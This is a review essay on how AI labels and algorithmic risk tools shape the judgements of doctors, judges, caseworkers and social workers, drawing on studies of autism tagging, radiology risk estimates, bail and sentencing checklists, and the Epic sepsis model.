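When a finding fits two diagnoses equally well, a doctor who already leans towards one of them distorts the evidence if she takes the finding as support for it. Psychologists call this predecisional information distortion, and Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, describe it as well established. They also examined whether the scales used to measure distortion can themselves change how people evaluate the evidence. The distortion favours whichever diagnosis the doctor currently prefers, so an AI label could plausibly trigger it by leading her to prefer the diagnosis it names.

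Software can also do some of the reinterpreting. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program called ADIS in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. ADIS checks a child's medical notes one sentence at a time and tags each sentence that seems to meet one of seven criteria for autism in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. It then counts the tags and suggests whether the child has autism. For example, it tags "He does not interact much with other children" as a social difficulty. The boy might be shy or new to the school, but the clinician now sees the sentence underlined as evidence of autism. A slider sets how strict the tagging is, and moving it can change the suggested diagnosis.

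Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read the notes of four real children, two of them with ADIS, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. They decided correctly 57% of the time with ADIS and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. For two of the eight children in the study, ADIS suggested the wrong answer. The table shows how many decisions were correct when participants had ADIS:

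| | ADIS was right | ADIS was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Had completed medical training | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| Had not completed it | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The trainees' 0% accuracy when ADIS was wrong comes from only four decisions. The results for one of the two children, whom the researchers call River, are also weak evidence. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that River had autism, while ADIS suggested that River did not. Two of the six participants with ADIS decided correctly, compared with three of the six without it.

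These results show whether clinicians followed the suggestion, but not whether the tags changed how they saw the child's behaviour. Participants wrote down what they would tell a specialist, and 18% of these notes used the DSM's terminology. Comparing notes written with and without the tags would have been a good test of reinterpretation, but Leroy and colleagues compared trained clinicians with trainees instead.

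### Stopping the search

Timing people is one way to detect whether they settle on a diagnosis too soon. A student should finish faster if a misleading detail makes her stop early, but take longer if it gives her another possibility to weigh. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 58 medical students and attributed their errors to stopping too soon. However, distracting details in the cases misled these students, and the researchers did not give them a suggested diagnosis.

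Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, had Dutch medical interns read six invented referral letters from general practitioners. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. Interns listed an average of 1.9 alternative diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.5 with a correct one and 1.4 with a wrong one.

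However, the suggestions did not significantly affect accuracy, and interns did not finish faster with one. The main analysis included only 39 interns, so it could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The interns also listed their alternatives after they had diagnosed all six patients, so the lists may not reflect what they considered at the time. A shorter list isn't necessarily worse if the missing diagnoses were unlikely.

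*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) found no clear evidence in three experiments with British family physicians that a long list of suggestions keeps doctors searching. In the first experiment, 194 physicians gave an initial diagnosis for each of two patients. For one of the patients, they then saw a list of about 20 possible diagnoses before getting more information. They changed their initial diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 47% without it.

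The physicians' own certainty mattered more. Those who were very sure of their initial diagnosis searched less, evaluated new information with more bias and considered fewer alternatives. In the first experiment, each extra point of certainty on a ten-point scale was associated with about 20% lower odds of changing the diagnosis. Certainty was not randomly assigned, and some of these physicians may have had good reason to be certain. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that physicians may become more confident and more biased when they see their own diagnosis among the suggestions. If so, an AI label could discourage further searching most when it matches the physician's initial diagnosis, and nobody would notice its influence in those cases.

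### Acting on a label despite a different assessment

Radiologists grade a scan and then choose what to do next, so researchers can check whether the grade and the plan agree. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each resident saw some estimates in the right risk band and others in the wrong one. The wrong estimates were typically about 41 percentage points away from the right ones. Residents gave each case a BI-RADS grade and chose a plan, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

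Residents chose the right plan 84% of the time when the estimates were right and 67% when they were wrong. Their grades were right 73% and 62% of the time, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Almost all of the drop in correct plans was among residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77% to 45%. Accuracy among fourth- and fifth-year residents fell only from 91% to 89%.

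The researchers report that when residents graded a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, 19.4% still changed the plan to follow the AI. They found the reverse, a wrong grade with the right plan, in only 4.3% of evaluations. They conclude that trainees can keep their own judgement about what a scan shows while handing the AI responsibility for what to do about it.

But the comparison doesn't match the study's own totals. Of the 150 decisions with a wrong estimate, 93 had the right grade and 101 had the right plan. If 18 of the 93 correct grades (19.4%) came with a wrong plan, the rest of the table has to look like this:

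| | Right plan | Wrong plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right grade | 75 | 18 | 93 |
| Wrong grade | 26 | 31 | 57 |
| Total | 101 | 49 | 150 |

The grade must therefore have been wrong and the plan right in 26 decisions, or 17% of the total, not 4.3%. Whatever the exact numbers, this was more common than a right grade with a wrong plan, because there were eight more correct plans than correct grades.

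The 19.4% could still be accurate, but it doesn't show that residents changed their plans. Each resident saw each case only once, with the AI's estimate already there, so nobody knows what they would have planned without it. Some would probably have chosen a plan that didn't match their grade anyway. A mismatch can also be reasonable. A resident might grade the reported findings as probably harmless and still order a biopsy because she believes the AI's estimate of a 70% risk. She has combined two pieces of evidence, although she gave one too much weight.

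### Treating patients by a wrong label

In the experiments so far, participants never learned what happened to their patients. Doctors might stop relying on a label if they saw that it made no difference to how patients recovered. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with two online experiments.

The researchers asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately found out whether that patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

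At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it. The first experiment included 105 physicians and the second had 118 different ones:

| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
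|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed in them after 60 patients. In the second experiment, they also rated a useless drug as moderately effective. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training doesn't seem to have helped much.

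In the first experiment, the mistake mainly harmed "low" patients. Physicians left about 13 of the 30 untreated, and about seven of those 13 would have recovered only with the drug. The corresponding number among "high" patients was less than two.

Neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinions of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels. The researchers measured these attitudes and opinions only in the first experiment.

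#### How following the label skews the evidence

A physician who treats more of the "high" patients will also see more of them recover. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients and 17 of the 30 "low" ones. At those rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" ones would recover. The physician's own decisions would account for the whole difference, even though the label would seem to predict recovery.

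She could avoid this mistake by comparing treated and untreated patients within each group. But she would have only about three untreated "high" patients, too few to learn much about how "high" patients do without the drug.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, so about 70% of each group recovered with or without it. But the average physician saw about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, compared with about eight "low" patients. A physician who judged the drug by how many of these recoveries she remembered would conclude that it worked better in the "high" group.

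The ratings are consistent with this explanation, since physicians who treated more of the "low" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. The correlation was 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. However, physicians who thought the drug worked would also have prescribed it more, so the correlation doesn't show whether the belief or the prescribing came first.

#### Were the physicians being unreasonable?

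Following the label at first was sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about each patient, and they had no reason to think the AI was wrong. They also had to leave some patients untreated to learn whether the drug worked, and patients who supposedly wouldn't respond were a natural choice.

Sixty patients may also have been too few to disprove the label. The average physician saw 70% of about 27 treated "high" patients recover, and 70% of about 17 treated "low" ones. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more about one time in six. A physician who strongly believed in the label at the start could therefore still reasonably expect a modest difference between the groups. Ratings collected partway through might have shown whether the physicians were learning slowly or not at all.

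Physicians' average rating of 51 for "low" patients in the first experiment was almost exactly right, but this could easily be a coincidence. A separate group of physicians gave nearly the same rating, 47.2, to a drug that did nothing.

Physicians may instead have answered a simpler question about what share of treated patients got better. That share was 70% for every group in both experiments, close to the ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 for "high" patients. This would explain why the ratings barely changed when the drug stopped working. On this reading, the "high" ratings were about right and the "low" ones were about 20 points too low, so the label still distorted the physicians' judgement.

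The physicians' belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them recovered. If the drug had added 50 percentage points to the recovery rate, only about five should have recovered untreated. But people often overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, so the AI was probably not the main cause of this error.

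Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference to a system that physicians probably assumed someone had tested. They think physicians might have paid more attention to the recoveries if the instructions had called the AI experimental. Every physician received AI labels, so the experiments don't show whether labels from a human expert would have had the same effect.

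Real doctors know a patient's history, other illnesses and response to earlier treatment, any of which might reveal that a label is wrong. But they rarely get such clear feedback. Results may take months, some patients never come back, and few doctors leave similar patients untreated for comparison. It isn't obvious whether doctors in a clinic would find it easier or harder to notice a bad label.

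Some other evidence suggests that doctors are slow to adjust to a source's track record. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents did not accept more wrong diagnoses after a run of correct suggestions, nor did a run of wrong suggestions lead them to make more mistakes on later cases where the suggestion was correct. This is reassuring about blind trust, but it also suggests that a few visible errors would not necessarily make doctors more careful.

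### Does naming a category change the decision?

When software supplies a category, it does the categorizing that a professional might otherwise do herself or skip. Psychologists have studied whether categorizing affects what people decide.

In one story that Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014) used in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, a professor can bring only one careers book to a meeting with a student. She can't remember who the student is, but 65% of her class are science majors and 35% are business majors:

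| | Useful to science majors | Useful to business majors | Chance that the book is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's book | 65% | 3% | 43% |
| Jones's book | 41% | 78% | 54% |

If she considers only the more likely category, she will bring Smith's book. But Jones's book is the better choice because it is fairly useful whichever kind of student turns up. The last column, which participants did not see, shows each book's average usefulness, weighted by the chance of each major.

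Participants chose the option that was best overall in 56% of such stories, and in 70% when the researchers added a third option and checked that participants knew the probabilities. People usually do worse when they make predictions. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research in which people estimated how likely a stranger was to examine the doors. The stranger was probably an estate agent but might have been a burglar, and people mostly ignored the second possibility.

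Participants often chose the compromise option even when one category was at least 90% likely and the other hardly mattered, so they weren't simply good at weighing categories. In one version, the researchers had participants name the more likely category before deciding, which made no significant difference. Naming a category therefore doesn't necessarily make people forget the others, at least when the information about them is still on the screen. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia" lacks the numbers she needs to choose a treatment that also covers the other possibilities.

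In other experiments, categorising did change decisions. *Brainwave Phase Stability* summarises several in which people looked at faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw, some after first classifying each face as "good" or "bad". In one experiment with narrow faces, participants who classified them chose "bad" 83% of the time. They attacked 63% of the faces they called "bad" and 41% of those they called "good", or about 59% overall. Participants who made no classification attacked 69% of the time. If classifying the faces had only put into words what people were already thinking, the two overall attack rates should have been about the same. With wide faces, the rates were nearly equal, at 38% and 39%.

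Humr, Canan and Demir (2025) argue in *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* that designers of AI decision support should take such effects into account. They cite research in which a mismatch also appeared when a computer supplied the category. But in the face experiments, categorising made people less likely to attack narrow faces, even though they called most of them "bad", so the experiments don't support a simple rule that naming a label makes people more likely to act on it.

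*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) reports an experiment on trust in AI. The 192 participants, mostly online workers and some military graduate students, saw images with labels from a simulated AI. Some had to agree or disagree with each label, while others only acknowledged it. Those who gave an opinion were more willing to delegate the task to the AI, although its labels were right only 48% of the time, which participants did not know. The study did not measure whether anyone became worse at spotting errors. Even so, its result is a reason not to assume that an "agree" button will make hospital staff more sceptical.

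### Labels carried forward in records

In *Sorting Things Out*, the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined how classification systems shape institutions. Their examples include the International Classification of Diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Vinas and colleagues cite Bowker and Star for the idea that every culture classifies things and that classifications often influence people without their noticing.

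This suggests that a case can come to fit a category without any professional changing her mind. If a form requires a diagnosis and has no option for "uncertain", a doctor who thinks pneumonia is slightly more likely than a clot will enter "pneumonia". Her doubts may never reach the next doctor, who could reasonably take the entry as an established diagnosis. Doctors call this build-up of unsupported certainty "diagnosis momentum". Bowker and Star's historical examples make this process plausible, but they can't show how often it happens with AI labels.

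Staal and colleagues tested one step of this process, in which a diagnosis passes from one doctor to another in a letter. Interns listed fewer alternatives when the letter suggested a diagnosis, but their accuracy was not measurably lower. The letters only suggested the diagnosis, and interns might have questioned it less if it had appeared in the record as a fact.

None of the experiments described here followed a label through several entries in a patient's record. To do that, researchers could give otherwise identical records different first labels and have a series of clinicians each add a note. They could then count how many notes still mentioned doubt and measure how long it took someone to correct a wrong label. In real hospitals, they could track the labels that later turned out to be wrong and record whether each first came from software or a clinician.

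Software could also add labels to many more records. In the autism study, 15 of the 21 participants wanted ADIS to evaluate every record at their facility automatically, which could attach a suggested diagnosis to children no clinician had suspected of having autism. Fifteen also wanted to be able to download its results as a document, and 11 wanted to forward them by email.

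## Risk categories in courts and public services

Professionals sometimes act on a label they don't believe, and fear of blame is one possible reason. Court records can help researchers distinguish these cases from ones where the label changed the professional's mind, because the records cover thousands of similar decisions and often include the facts behind each label.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), a study of sentencing in Virginia, describes almost all criminal-justice risk tools as weighted checklists. Staff answer a list of questions, each answer is worth some points, and the total determines whether a defendant is classed as "low", "moderate" or "high" risk. These checklists don't require machine learning, and they may be nearly as accurate as tools that use it. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a rule based only on a defendant's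 age and past missed court dates predicted future missed dates about as well as machine-learning models that used 64 facts.

### How a cut-off makes a test possible

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions that court officers in Kentucky filled in about each defendant in 2011. Suppose a man has another case pending (seven points), a past failure to appear in court (two), past misdemeanour convictions (two) and a history of drug abuse (two). His total is 13, which is "moderate" risk. An old felony conviction would bring his total to 14, which is "high" risk.

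Defendants with 13 points are labelled "moderate" and those with 14 "high", but they are nearly alike. Comparing them reveals much more about the effect of the label than comparing all "moderate" defendants with all "high" ones, because the full groups differ in many other ways. If judges' decisions change gradually as the score rises and then jump at the cut-off, the label is the likely cause of the jump. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

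A study of a risk tool in routine use has an advantage over a randomised trial in that judges see the label in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees a score in only some of her cases may give it less weight than one who always sees it. Trials such as the one in Dane County, which withheld the printout in about half of the cases, could therefore underestimate the effect of using a tool in every case. Raji and Liu support their argument with a mathematical model and a simulation rather than observations of judges, so it is only a reason to interpret such trials cautiously.

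The cut-off comparison measures the label's effect only on people close to the cut-off, who may be a small share of defendants. It also cannot isolate that effect if something besides the label changes at the cut-off, as happened in Kentucky.

### Bail in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 first bail decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offence. The judge then decided in a few minutes whether to require money for release. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the number of points.

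In June 2011, a new state law added a recommendation. The legislature wanted to reduce the number of people in jail, and it left the checklist itself unchanged:

| Points | What the judge heard | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | Release without money bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | Release without money bail |
| 14–24 | High | None |

The legislature made a policy choice to recommend release without money bail for defendants who scored below 14 points. The two bands below that cut-off covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing defendants without money bail in only about a third. A cut-off of four points would have matched what judges were already doing. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

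After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones. That was an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%.

The comparison at the cut-off gives a smaller figure. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation can't account for the whole gap, because the label also changed at that point from "moderate" to "high". People just above the line were also more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60%, compared with 40% just below). Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Albright therefore subtracted the old gap from the new one:

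12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

Only 16% of defendants just above the line got release without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some may have been considering it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using it by looking at the cut-off between "low" and "moderate", where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, she concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30–40%. The pre-law figures are noisy because they cover less than three months of cases.

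These results show that the recommendation influenced judges. Albright did not measure whether the additional people released came back to court or committed new crimes, so the results don't establish over-reliance.

### Following a recommendation without believing it

Most judges knew the risk level before the law, so the recommendation gave them little new information about a defendant. Albright argues that it changed who would take the blame. The public can see a judge's mistake if someone she releases commits a crime, but if she sets bail that a harmless person can't pay, nobody finds out that he was harmless. A recommendation to release lets her shift blame to the legislature if the person she releases commits a crime.

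Her model can be put simply. Let m be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Let C be the cost to her reputation if he does so after she releases him, and let D be the cost she expects from setting money bail, which may keep him in jail. She will release him without money bail if:

m × C < D

which is the same as m < D / C. If C is 10 and D is 1, she releases people whose risk she puts below 10%. If the recommendation halves C to 5, she releases people below 20%. She would now release a man whose risk she puts at 15%, although her opinion of him hasn't changed.

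The best evidence for this comes from defendants who were obviously low-risk. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored zero points. Judges would hardly need a label for these defendants, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Judges may also have followed the recommendations for reasons other than blame. Some may simply have wanted to comply with a new law, and others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* offers a general model of this, in which decision-makers treat a recommendation as a default and are reluctant to depart from it. The recommendation may also have given judges some information after all. The label "moderate" doesn't specify how many such defendants get into trouble, but a judge might reasonably infer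 from the law that the number was small enough to accept. Under every explanation except this last one, a judge could follow the recommendation and still think the defendant too risky to release.

Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern among sex offenders in Virginia. The state's tool could only recommend longer sentences, and only for people with higher scores. It did lengthen sentences for people just above the cut-offs, but after the state adopted it, sentences for the sex offenders in the study fell overall. One explanation is that a low score protected lenient judges from blame. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner whose crimes while on release featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Another is that the tool convinced judges that these offenders were less dangerous than the judges had thought, but Stevenson and Doleac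 find this less satisfying because the scores only ranked offenders and gave no probability of reoffending.

### Did overrides improve bail decisions?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city often released defendants whom a tool had recommended detaining, which suggests that avoiding blame was not their only concern. The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. A checklist scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and the highest score produced a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations, compared with 12% of recommendations to release.

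The 54% may overstate how often judges meant to disagree. The researchers counted a defendant as released if he paid money bail, and a judge might have set an amount she thought he couldn't pay. The recommendations clearly had some influence, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where they changed from "release" to "detain".

To test whether the overrides improved decisions, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the checklist at the same release rate. If a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, she is compared with a policy of releasing the 800 with the lowest scores. Her overrides have helped if fewer of her 800 miss court or get arrested. Matching the release rate avoids treating a judge as inaccurate just because she is more lenient than the people who designed the tool.

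The selective labels problem arises here too, because the judge will have detained some of the people the checklist would have released. The researchers could get around this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases are a good guide to how low-scoring defendants behave in general. The researchers then extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if all such defendants went free.

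On average, overrides increased the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 19 more people for a judge who releases 800. About 90% of judges did worse than the checklist, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the checklist, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify all of them reliably.

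The better and worse judges overrode the checklist at similar rates and for defendants with similar observable characteristics, so a court could not identify its best judges by counting overrides. The judges seem to have differed in how they used information outside the checklist. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

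This is strong evidence of under-reliance, but it comes from a court where judges had little chance to learn anything more. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted under five minutes. A judge who heard from a prosecutor and a prepared defence lawyer might have better reasons to depart from a score. The study also compares judges who had the checklist with the checklist alone, not with judges who had no checklist. The tool may therefore have improved judges' decisions even though most of their overrides made things worse.

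### When judges and the tool have different goals

The law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. At sentencing, judges also consider how much punishment a person deserves, which makes it harder to tell whether an override was a mistake.

Virginia introduced its checklist for non-violent offenders statewide in 2002. It applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's guidelines would otherwise recommend jail or prison. Officials set the cut-off to select the quarter with the lowest risk of reoffending. For these people, the front page of the judge's worksheet had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

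Offenders just inside the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for one. They also became harsher with higher-scoring people, so the total number of people behind bars didn't fall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either.

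Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but judges have long been lenient with young defendants because they consider them less blameworthy. After the checklist came in, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Someone who cares only about preventing crime would see this leniency as under-reliance, but a judge can accept that a 19-year-old's score is accurate and still think the defendant deserves a second chance.

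Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the checklist had the most influence, judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. In another version of her Kentucky paper, Albright reports that some judges followed the release recommendation more often than others, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

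A tool's influence can also fade. Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find them useful. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an earlier Kentucky evaluation in which judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as official support for it weakened, fell just as sharply. A study of a tool's first year could therefore misrepresent its later use.

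### How judges describe using the scores

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023. Many doubted the risk scores but still found them useful when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said he looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but when he had rushed into court without preparing, he went straight to the number in the file.

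Other judges relied on the score or dismissed it depending on what they thought of the case. Judge Garcia rejected a high score for a 62-year-old with a tiny amount of crack cocaine because the score came from a long criminal history. She also detained a man with a low score because he was carrying a high-capacity ammunition magazine, and the checklists in these courts did not count weapons. She may well have been right in both cases. But a judge who accepts a score only when it matches her own view gets very little from it, and it can make her more confident without making her more accurate.

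The interviews also give some direct evidence about blame. Judge Hall, who sometimes released a defendant against a victim's wishes, told Esthappan, "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification". Esthappan concludes that judges mentioned scores in court when it was politically helpful and disregarded them when it wasn't. He also points out that a judge takes a political risk by releasing someone with a high score but usually faces no consequences for detaining someone with a low one.

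This fits Albright's explanation, although interviews can't show how often it happens. Judges may not know why they made a decision, and few would tell a researcher that they followed a score because they feared newspaper coverage. The 27 judges interviewed were also volunteers, out of 61 who handled such hearings in the four courts.

### What a low override rate shows

Public services differ enormously in how often staff depart from a tool:

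| Setting | What the tool produced | How often staff departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Release | 12% |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Detain | 54% |
| Sentencing in Virginia | Alternative punishment | 57% |
| Sentencing in Virginia | No alternative punishment | 27% |
| US immigration detention | Detain | Almost never |
| Polish job centres | One of three profiles | Under 1% |
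| Spanish police | Risk level for domestic violence | About 5% |

The immigration figures come from Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Hausman suggests that the officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain because they lacked a judge's independence. An officer who answers to a supervisor may not feel free to reject the recommendation, even if she disagrees with it.

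If staff nearly always follow a tool, whoever controls it can change thousands of decisions by editing it. Albright cites Hausman's finding that ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency's risk tool stopped recommending release. The tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendation may not explain the whole fall. Hausman worries more broadly that an agency can change its policy this way without the public noticing.

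From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, could get very little. Caseworkers could change a profile, but a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

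Like any agreement rate, that figure can't show how often caseworkers followed a wrong profile, and they may have followed some they didn't believe. But it does set a limit on how much their review can have achieved. If 10% of profiles were wrong, caseworkers would have corrected fewer than 6% of the mistakes, even if every change they made was a correction. A government that defends such a system by saying a human makes the final decision should have to explain how so few changes could be enough.

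Staff can influence a category before the computer produces it. Esthappan cites research in which court officers adjusted the information they entered until the tool gave the result they wanted. A caseworker could do the same by helping a client rephrase an answer. The records would then show complete agreement between the caseworker and the tool, even though the caseworker had rejected the original profile.

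The rules for overriding a category also affect how often people keep it. In Spain, police officers answer a questionnaire about each report of domestic violence, and a system called VioGén assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the assigned level about 95% of the time. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, which is sensible if a level that is too low could lead to a woman's death. But the 95% therefore includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high, so it doesn't measure how often officers agree with the system.

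Staff can notice wrong scores on the job. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives each report of suspected child abuse or neglect a score from 1 to 20, which hotline workers use to help decide whether to investigate. A fault once caused the software to show incorrect scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the workers' decisions with the scores the software should have shown, and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding the highest scores required a supervisor's approval.

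The hotline workers could question the caller and look up the family's records themselves, which the mid-Atlantic judges mostly could not do. Their success suggests that overrides help when staff have good information of their own. It would be a mistake to expect the same from a caseworker who has only the questionnaire that produced the profile.

### Social workers' notes

Software can also shape a case before anyone calculates a score. Some English councils have tried Magic Notes, a tool from Beam that records a social worker's conversation with a client and drafts the written assessment. Assessment forms usually have set headings, such as health, housing and risks, so the software has to sort each remark under one of them.

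Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "I manage, most days." An AI-generated draft could put this under "Strengths" as evidence that she is coping, or under "Risks" as a sign that on some days she isn't. The social worker might have been able to tell from the way the mother said it which reading was closer to the truth. If the social worker approves the draft unchanged, a manager who reads the file later will see only the reading in the draft.

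The headings are much older than the software, and a tired social worker who writes up a visit from memory can also put a remark in the wrong place or forget it. A recording could help her correct these mistakes if she has time to go back to it. Whether the software improves on her memory probably depends on how carefully she checks the draft. Councils that buy the tool to save time will be tempted to treat the hours of checking as time lost.

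## What the evidence from deployed clinical systems shows

An alert system may work well in a demonstration, but patients benefit only if busy hospital staff respond to it well. Researchers have four main ways to study whether this happens, each suited to a different question.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | Does it reveal reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
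| Accuracy on stored data | Run the model on old records, usually from the place that supplied its training data | Whether the model can tell cases apart | No, because nobody acts on the output |
| Validation at another site | Run it on patients from a different hospital | Whether it stays accurate with new patients | Not by itself, because it scores the model and not the staff |
| Trials with patients | Give the system to some clinicians, or use it for some patients, and compare them with the rest | Whether care or health improves | Only the net effect, unless researchers also check responses to right and wrong outputs |
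| Monitoring after release | Track outputs, responses and outcomes in everyday use | Whether accuracy or responses change over time | Yes, if someone works out which outputs were right |

Evidence lower in the table is closer to what patients experience, but it doesn't replace the evidence above it. A poor validation result is enough reason to reject a system, and a validation study costs far less than a trial. Even a good trial can't show whether a software update released two years later has made the system worse.

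### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Sánchez, hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a validation based on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Its alerts had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of them were correct.

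The 12% depends on how common sepsis is. The published figures fit a rate of about 6.6%, so 1,000 stays would look like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 181 alerts (12%) are correct, partly because sepsis is rare. The 44 missed patients are a clearer sign of a bad model, because sensitivity doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

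#### Why no single clinician could notice

A doctor caring for 100 of these patients would see about 18 alerts, two of them correct. She would notice the false alarms, but better sepsis models also produce many of them. She also couldn't always tell which alerts were false, because when a patient got antibiotics after an alert and recovered, the alert might have been wrong or the treatment might have worked.

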